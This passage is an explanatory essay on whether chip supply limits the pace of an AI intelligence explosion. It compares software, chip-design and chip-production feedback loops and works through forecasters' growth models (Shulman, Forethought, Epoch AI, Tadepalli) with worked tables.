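# Chip production as the limit on an intelligence explosion, and the limits that would follow it

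## The argument that chips set the pace of an AI takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one, so that years of progress take months or less. "Takeoff" is a looser term for the same thing. AI systems run on specialised computer chips, which are made in a small number of very expensive factories that take years to build. Some forecasters therefore expect the supply of chips to determine how fast a takeoff could go for at least part of the way, though they disagree about which part.

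The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the modern chip industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He had sketched this idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. In both passages Good discusses design but not how long the better machine takes to build, and the argument about chips starts from that omission.

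The first step in Good's chain, AI doing AI research, is already happening in part. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, a leading AI developer, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

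### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI can improve AI. They differ mainly in how long one cycle of improvement takes.

The software loop covers everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data, and techniques for getting more out of a finished model. AI finds an improvement, the developer uses it to train a new model, and the new model looks for the next improvement. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a leading model. Fine-tuning an existing model is quicker.

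In the chip technology loop, AI makes each chip better. It would do the research that engineers now do at Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and at ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines TSMC uses to print them. The number of factories stays the same, but fitting the new technology into them and then printing enough new chips to matter takes many months.

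In the full version of the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories that make more chips. Those chips are used to train AI that designs better robots. This loop is the slowest because a chip factory, or fab, takes years to build.

These are rough averages, and each loop contains faster and slower parts. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time to complete a loop once the "generation time". Ord puts it at seconds for an AI that rewrites the program around itself, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to the light-based printing method that ASML's best machines use.

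Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the same order, starting with software. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies own the data on how their staff do it. Chip research relies on know-how passed from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. If software improvements alone could make progress accelerate, with the number and quality of chips held fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. If acceleration required all three loops, it would be a full-stack intelligence explosion.

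### Why software would move first

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has greatly influenced how people in AI picture a takeoff, argued for this order in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

He begins with labour. If an AI worker can stand in for a human one, twice as many computers can run twice as many workers. A software gain has the same effect with no new computers at all: halve the computing that a model needs, and the same chips run two copies where they ran one. So every gain enlarges the workforce that looks for the next gain. Against this, ideas get harder to find. Shulman's guess was that each doubling of software efficiency takes perhaps 25 to 35 percent more effort than the one before. But the workforce has meanwhile doubled. Take 30 percent: the next doubling needs 1.3 times the work from 2 times the workers, and so takes 0.65 times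 as long. He put the doubling time in 2023 at about eight months. On this arithmetic the next doubling would take about five months and the one after that under three and a half. (The sum assumes that AI already does all the research and that workers are the only thing research needs. A good deal hangs on the second assumption.)

Shulman agreed that AI could do a great deal to improve chip design. If the equivalent of a million people replaced the roughly ten thousand who design chips at Nvidia, they would soon find most of the improvements that existing production lines allow. But a better design, he told Patel, "only applies to the chips you make after that". Better software can go onto every chip already in the data centre, which makes software the better place to start. Making more chips per year, rather than better ones, requires building fabs.

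The argument depends on the difference between the stock of AI chips, which is all the chips in use, and output, which is the number that factories add each year. In an invented example, the stock is 100 chips and factories add 100 a year. Everything is counted in chip-equivalents, where one chip-equivalent is the work that one of the original chips would do with the original software.

| Change at the start | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 4 years |
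|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 200 | 500 |
| Start building fabs that double output in three years' time | 125 | 200 | 600 |
| Every new chip is twice as good | 150 | 300 | 900 |
| Software is twice as good | 250 | 400 | 1,000 |

After three months, the factories have added 25 chips, bringing the fleet from 100 to 125. Doubling the quality of the 25 new chips gives the fleet the computing power of 150 original chips, while doubling the efficiency of the software gives it the equivalent of 250, because better software runs on every chip. The row for better chips is also optimistic, because it is based on the new design entering production on the first day. If that took many months, the figure would be 125, the same as with no improvement.

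The last column shows that after four years, the old chips are a small part of the fleet and the better chip design has nearly caught up with the software improvement. Software's advantage is that its gains take effect sooner, which matters most if they come quickly one after another. The size of this advantage also depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If the factories added 400 chips a year instead of 100, the better design would raise the three-month total by half, from 200 to 300, compared with only a fifth in the table. Rapid growth in chip output therefore weakens Shulman's argument somewhat.

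The table measures effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Ord writes the labour of AI researchers in the same form, L = C × A, where C is the computing power that a developer gives to AI research and A is the efficiency of the AI. This measures how much work the AI does but not how clever the work is, so Ord prefers to call growth in A an efficiency explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound on what might happen. A also depends partly on C. Shulman pointed out that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and train larger, more efficient models, so part of what researchers record as software progress is due to the chips.

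In Shulman's scenario, "software runs ahead" at first, but its gains dwindle as algorithms approach the best that a given chip can support. The pace depends on better chips, more fabs, energy and eventually robots only after that. He expects AI to be far beyond human ability by then, with enough computing power in one very large training cluster to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

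Shulman also doubted that fabs must always be slow to expand. A year later, in another podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he argued that TSMC and ASML expand much more slowly than they could, because new capacity is a risky investment if demand falls and because skilled staff are hard to find and train. A takeoff would ease both problems by bringing enormous returns on every chip and an unlimited supply of engineering skill.

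### What makes a step rate-limiting

A step in a process is rate-limiting if speeding up the other steps hardly changes the overall pace. Ord retells a toy model, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that shows how much the pace can depend on which step is rate-limiting. Solomonoff supposed that AIs took over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year. In the model, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

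Suppose instead that one of the first two years goes on thinking and the other on building and installing equipment, and that only the thinking speeds up. The doublings take 2 years, then 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. However fast the researchers think, no doubling takes less than one year, because construction now limits the pace. Ord shows more generally that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. If the generation time stops shrinking and each generation still improves the AI by a fixed proportion, growth settles into a steady exponential, which could still be very fast.

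When one scarce input becomes plentiful, another becomes the limit, much as speeding up one slow step in a process leaves another to set the pace. Patel asked Shulman what would happen if chip technology stopped improving. Shulman answered that manufacturers could still mass-produce the same chip and lower its price, perhaps cutting the cost of computing by another factor of ten. Electricity would then be the limit. He put its share of the cost at somewhere above 1% and rising slowly towards 10%. At 10%, free chips would cut the cost of computing to a tenth of what it was, and the whole of the remaining bill would be for power, so no further saving on chips would be possible.

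Some other limit could also slow a takeoff before chips do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points to research tasks that AI cannot yet do. Cheaper and more numerous AI workers speed up all the other work until those tasks take up most of the time. The claim that chips are the bottleneck therefore applies to a particular stage of a takeoff, and forecasters who make it often have different stages in mind.

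### The early claim and the late claim

The early claim is that scarce chips slow software progress from the start. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's reasoning before arguing against it. Machine learning researchers find out what works by running experiments, and each experiment uses computing power, which this report calls research compute. Better planning can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point, beyond which a million extra AI researchers only lengthen the queue for the same machines. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if the number of chips is fixed. Economists have a formula for this situation, in which output approaches a ceiling as labour grows without limit.

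Forethought's most direct reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments too. If an algorithm halves the computing needed for a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that those models keep growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data there is suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at huge scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

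Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the months that a training run takes as a separate obstacle from the shortage of computing power for experiments. More efficient training would shorten the runs, and developers can keep improving an existing model while a new one trains.

On the late claim, software drives progress at first, and chips set the pace only once software gains run out. In Shulman's version, this happens because the algorithms get close to the best possible. Forethought thinks that the shortage of experiments is a real but weak limit, which does little at first but could well stop the acceleration after software efficiency has grown by a few factors of ten. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a different case, in which researchers know how to make a more capable system but lack the machines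 to run it. In its illustration, which uses invented numbers, superhuman AI needs 100 times the computing power of human-level AI, and the effective supply grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. Supply takes about 18 years to grow a hundredfold at that rate, so researchers would face a long wait unless they had a large reserve of spare capacity. A faster-growing supply would shorten the wait in proportion.

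One scenario that Forethought finds plausible resembles the late claim. In it, a rapid software explosion multiplies effective compute by about a thousand and then slows, and a slower acceleration through chips follows some time later. Its "gradual" scenario has no such burst, and progress builds slowly until all three loops are running. The early claim predicts roughly the same pattern, though progress would look the same from outside if ideas became harder to find too quickly.

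Under the early claim, chip factories limit how fast AI can advance from the beginning, and a government that can count chips can roughly estimate that pace, but under the late claim the limit arrives only after the most dangerous period. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware or on rules for models above some threshold of computing power, and Forethought warns that fast software progress would quickly make such measures out of date.

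### Evidence that could tell them apart

The clearest test of the early claim would be to give a laboratory far more researchers but no more chips, and see how its rate of progress changed. No company has an incentive to run this test. Companies add AI workers and chips together and, for the reason Shulman gave, this makes it hard to tell which produced the gains. Fast software progress while the number of chips was also growing fast is therefore weak evidence against the early claim. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Those figures would be more useful. Experiments can address the crux more directly by checking whether methods that AI finds on small models still work on large ones.

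The late claim needs different evidence. It depends on how much further software can improve, which is very hard to estimate, and on how quickly the chip industry can raise its output with AI's help. Forecasters have more to go on for the second question, because they can use records of past expansions and engineers' knowledge of the machinery.

A chip shortage in the market means that buyers want more chips than factories make. It supports the early claim only if it leaves researchers short of chips. Most developers also use chips to train final models and serve paying customers, and a developer that ran short could cut those uses before it cut its experiments.

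## Growth models with a fixed number of chips

The early claim depends on how much faster software would improve if AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. Economists have long asked the same question about factories that gain workers but no machines, and AI forecasters have borrowed their equations. Nobody has good measurements to put into these equations, so they cannot settle the question, but they do show which measurements matter most and how far apart the possible answers are.

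### A ceiling on the speed of research

The usual choice is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is the labour of AI researchers and Y is the speed of software progress. Each equals 1 today, so Y = 10 means ten times today's speed. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Labour can then make up for missing compute without limit, though with diminishing returns. When ρ is below 0, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one puts a ceiling on Y.

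The ceiling is the value Y approaches as L grows with K held at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Software could then improve at most 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were. The table gives the speed for other values, with α at 0.5 and compute fixed.

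| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The rows hardly differ with ten times the labour, but with a hundred thousand times the labour, the value in the bottom row is nearly sixty times that in the top row. The dispute is almost entirely about which row is right, and records from a period when the research workforce grew tenfold would do little to settle it.

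For any amount of research compute K, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) × K, so doubling the compute doubles the ceiling. A developer whose research had reached the ceiling could speed up only as fast as it got more chips, which is the early claim in its simplest form.

The ceiling also depends a good deal on the weight α. At the starting point, α equals the percentage gain in speed from 1% more compute, which should be close to compute's share of research spending if companies spend sensibly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put this share at roughly two thirds. Raising α from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to under 8 at ρ = −0.2.

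### A number borrowed from manufacturing

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) uses a model of this kind to make the sceptical case. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not, assuming that research needs only researchers. Erdil and Barnett thought that assumption was probably wrong, because researchers also need data from experiments.

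They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing. One study had put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. They wrote that with a value like that, a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

As supporting evidence, Erdil and Barnett noted that among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, though, as they pointed out, it does not show that labour could not replace them. They also noted that programmers had already automated much of their work with little visible effect on the pace of science. This second observation is now dated, because most of the automation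 came after they wrote. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Erdil and Barnett called their evidence low-quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more. They concluded that AI research probably has bottlenecks of this sort because most of the economy does, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims otherwise.

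### Does the number apply to AI research?

Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks largely as a reply to this argument. He reports that published economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. He thinks ρ for AI research is closer to zero than almost all of these estimates.

His most general complaint is that the estimates are extrapolated too far. The studies behind them typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Economists chose the formula because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0 equally.

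The strength of the bottleneck also depends on how much time there is to adjust. Most estimates compare one year with the next. Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, and the Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run growth fairly well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a factory that suddenly gains workers cannot use them all with the machines it has, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new ratio of workers to machines. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to make that adjustment in days or weeks. They might, but they would need experiments to find out which new research methods work, and experiments are in short supply.

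He also gives a deliberately absurd example, in which an unlimited number of AI workers replace the computer by doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. With a fixed number of chips this would be self-defeating, because the AI workers also run on chips and would use far more computing power than the experiment.

Manufacturing studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. In an explosion, AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster. The formula has no separate term for researcher quality. If better researchers only count as more L, the ceiling still holds, because it applies to any amount of L. They could exceed it only if they got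 more out of a given K, by choosing better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early. That seems likely up to a point, but how far it goes is unknown, and the survey covered only the range of human ability.

The objection that would most weaken Epoch AI's argument is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. It replaces compute in the formula with the number of experiments, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI labour also grows with software efficiency. When both inputs double, Y doubles, so the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce and never limits growth.

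The ceiling returns if the sceptics are right that only near-frontier experiments matter, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. If each uses 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only a hundred at once, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson replies that this argument would have predicted a slowdown in software progress over the previous ten years, which did not happen. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips in that time, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than before.

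That history is weaker evidence than it looks because it concerns the world as a whole. The leading developers increased their budgets enormously over the same decade, so each of them may have run about as many near-frontier experiments as ever. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from company data depending on whether they counted all research compute or near-frontier experiments.

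The same choice affects how to interpret another puzzle. The formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so a shortage of labour should limit research just as a shortage of compute does. Research compute has grown faster than research staff for years. At ρ = −0.4, staff should by now be the scarce input, and compute's share of research budgets should be shrinking. Ho and Whitfill put that share at two thirds, which does not suggest a decline. A sceptic can explain this by counting near-frontier experiments instead of total research compute, since the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way.

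Davidson's remaining argument is that a limit on compute stops AI progress only if it blocks every route to improvement. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, caution that some routes allow only limited gains. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two necessary processes each account for half of the total cost, making one of them nearly free only halves the total. AI that helps with only some of the work may therefore produce what they call a growth spurt.

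A judgement about the ceiling itself underlies these arguments. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited brainpower, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible, which puts ρ between about −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that critics can reasonably not share this intuition. No measurement supports it, and the argument would be circular if the intuition were the only evidence.

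Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines one as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold (five orders of magnitude) in under a year, without more hardware. A thousandfold increase that stopped for lack of experiments would not meet this demanding definition, though it would still be a very large event.

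### When progress feeds on itself

The ceiling limits how fast research can go. Whether each advance makes the next one come sooner depends also on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord derives the simplest condition from a standard model of innovation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant δ (delta) sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda), at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. A positive β (beta) means that ideas get harder to find as software improves. Putting in L = C × A for AI labour (computing power times efficiency, as before) and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

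growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. In this version, the number of chips, C, affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates, because C appears only in the constant part.

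Ho and Whitfill estimated r from counts of published papers and records of software efficiency, and their central estimates for three branches of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

The estimates are shaky, as Ho and Whitfill say. Paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields, and the uncertainty range extends below 1 for some branches. The estimates are also for a world in which research compute was growing. With chips fixed, only the labour input to research grows. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, the mildest form of bottleneck, this multiplies r by labour's weight, 1 − α. If compute's weight, α, is two thirds, this divides every estimate by three, and all of them fall below 1. Progress would still be faster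 after automation than before, but it would gradually slow.

### How far software alone could go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses these ideas to make a forecast. The forecast begins when AI can do all of AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They also hold the number of chips fixed and set σ to 1.

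Three quantities drive the result:

- The initial jump. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research. They put r, already adjusted for fixed compute, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limit. Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches the best that is possible.

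The last of these involves the most guesswork. By the estimate they use, a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, and they allow for two to six. They then add four to ten more for ways human learning itself falls short, which brings the total to between six and sixteen. People see little data in one lifetime, most of it has nothing to do with their work, and the skull limits the size of the brain. Even the low end of the total exceeds any gain in training efficiency on record.

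In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress then begins to slow. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, which includes gains from both better software and more chips. They found about a 60% chance that software alone produces at least three years' progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces at least ten. The chances of the same progress in four months were about 40% and 10%. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so three years' progress means a thousandfold increase.

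Accounting for training time hardly changed the results. In one variant, training runs have to take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles, so developers must use some of their software gains to shorten them.

Most of this comes from the initial jump. In the median case, software's doubling time immediately falls from three months to about 11 days, and each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Even without further acceleration, an eightfold jump yields eight years of software progress in one year, which is worth four years of overall progress because software accounts for half of recent progress in the model. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a 900-fold increase in labour can speed up research on the same chips. Software alone could deliver three years of progress in one at ρ = −0.2, but not quite at ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling of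 5.7 is lower than the median jump.

The forecast also depends on how much to reduce r for the lack of new chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate r in steps from image recognition data, and at one step they lower it from about 4 to 3 because research compute will no longer be growing. Ho and Whitfill would instead divide the 4 by three, which brings the final median to about 0.5 if the later steps are applied in proportion. Davidson and Houlden chose the smaller reduction partly because the number of near-frontier experiments has not been growing, so past progress took place without that help. The forecast therefore depends on the same unsettled question about which experiments count.

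Their choice of σ = 1 matters. If σ is below 1, labour's share of the combined effect of labour and compute on research falls as labour grows, and so does the return to adding more labour. With their median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, progress accelerates only while that share stays above 0.25/0.6, or 42%. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, then at ρ = −0.4 labour's share falls below 42% once labour has grown 2.3-fold. This may be how Epoch AI arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", a claim whose derivation Davidson could not find. The limit is 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 29-fold at ρ = −0.1, so a 900-fold increase in labour would exceed all three limits.

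Davidson is right that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference to the speed of research in the early stages, but on these figures it makes a large difference to whether research keeps getting faster. The figures are sensitive to r, however. If r starts at 2.4, also within the range he and Houlden use, labour can grow about 28-fold at ρ = −0.4 and about 800-fold at ρ = −0.2 before acceleration ends.

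### Work that AI researchers cannot share out

All these models assume that enough researchers will always produce some extra progress at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that this is strange when the numbers get large, because the standard equation implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, replaces that assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles everything in a car factory can make twice as many cars, but two research teams that make the same discovery have made only one. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces, have people or AIs do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this, such as software that lets many AI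 agents work on a project as a team, "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them at once.

What happens after automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than labour grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
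- If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but it is no longer enough.

Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a limit in AI research. The first is that large groups have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI has big advantages in this, because copies can start with the same knowledge and exchange complete records of their work. He expects a large but finite one-time gain from replacing people. The second reason is that experiments take time. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. More chips let developers do more runs at once, but shortening each run requires faster chips or better methods.

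This makes some delays easy to mistake for a chip shortage. If an experiment takes six weeks, a laboratory has to wait that long however many others it can run at once, so a larger chip supply would not help much. Nobody has measured how strong the limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more in the past, so historical data may contain little sign of the limit even if it is strong.

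### Two conditions for an explosion on fixed chips

Most of the models above begin with full automation and treat research labour as a single quantity. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, observes that in such models enough first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute does on those tasks.

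The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them holds up the rest. Human staff and chips stay fixed, and two limits follow.

One limit comes from the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI workers, research output could be no more than what the human staff would produce alone, divided by h^(1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that remain for people and σ is how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. At that value, infinitely many AI workers would raise research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Efficiency gains alone eventually run into this limit.

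The other comes from the size of the workforce. Research output cannot exceed the combined labour of the human staff and the AI workers that the chips can run. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the chips still run the same number of AI workers, now spread over more kinds of work. A fixed number of researchers cannot keep progress accelerating while ideas get harder to find, even if they can do every task.

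An explosion therefore needs both kinds of improvement. Suppose that a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human-only share by μ% (mu). With λ and β as before, the conditions are:

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Tadepalli rewrites each as a return that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by the human-only tasks doubles from that same doubling of effort. The smaller return determines how growth behaves in the long run.

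To estimate the efficiency return, he divides the growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold a year), with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that value, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to keep progress going at the same rate.

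Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly. He uses results from METR, a group that tests AI systems, on the length of task that AI completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. From this he estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. However, his estimate for long tasks depends on only 15 test tasks of more than four hours, all of which have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

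In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49%. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of the simulations.

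The rate of efficiency progress is also the input experts agree on least. One estimate in his pool is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 2.6-fold over eleven years. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

The model's chips only run AI researchers and are never used for experiments. It therefore leaves out the shortage that the early claim is about, and the 49% describes whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if experiments were no obstacle, as Tadepalli acknowledges. His appendix gives a figure for the growth of research inputs that includes experiment compute, 1.15 a year on the logarithmic scale instead of 0.86. Using it would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80.

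Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a given improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research in practice. This does not require knowing the right production function, since any bottleneck should show up as a smaller effect. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their rough calculation, each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate with chips and human staff held fixed. Speed-ups reported by AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The effect has been growing and could pass 15% soon, but it could fall back below that level later if AI labour became plentiful while experiments remained scarce.

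## Growth models in which AI also improves and builds chips

Holding the number of chips fixed keeps the mathematics simple, but factories would keep making chips during a takeoff, and AI would eventually help design better chips and build more factories. A model's results depend heavily on whether chip output keeps growing at its own pace or speeds up as AI improves.

### Chips that grow at a steady rate

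Effective compute is computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of C + growth rate of A

(These are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If C doubles in a year and A triples, effective compute grows sixfold, and 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79.)

The identity suggests that exponential growth in chips need not make a software intelligence explosion more likely, though people who estimate the odds with fixed chips sometimes say that it must. In an explosion, the growth rate of effective compute keeps rising. That rate is the sum of the growth rates of chips and software. Exponential chip growth adds a constant to the sum, which would make progress faster, but any rise in the rate over time has to come from software.

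This is a little too quick, because the software term depends on the chip term. With more chips, developers can run more AI researchers and more and larger experiments, all of which help to find better algorithms. The identity cannot settle how much this matters, but the equation for software progress from the previous section can:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, progress accelerates whether or not C grows. If r is below 1, progress on fixed chips gradually slows. If C grows steadily, the slowing stops when new chips add just enough research to make up for ideas getting harder to find. From then on, software grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as chips. The table shows the result if computing power doubles every year.

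| r | Software growth rate, as a multiple of the chip growth rate | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4-fold |
| 0.75 | 3 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 1,000-fold |

So the argument from the identity is right about lasting acceleration, except when r is exactly 1. But steady chip growth could still make progress much faster. At an r of 0.9, software's steady rate is about three years of recent progress every year. If software began well below its steady rate, progress would accelerate for several years as it approached that rate, and people at the time could not easily tell this from a true explosion.

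The table also supports a version of the early claim that does not assume a ceiling on research. Whenever r is below 1, software's long-run growth rate is proportional to that of chips, so halving chip growth halves every other growth rate, even if AI labour can substitute for every other input. The multiples are too high because the equation leaves out experiments. If compute for experiments has half the weight in research, and labour can still replace it as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas function, software at an r of 0.9 grows 1.6 times as fast as chips instead of nine times.

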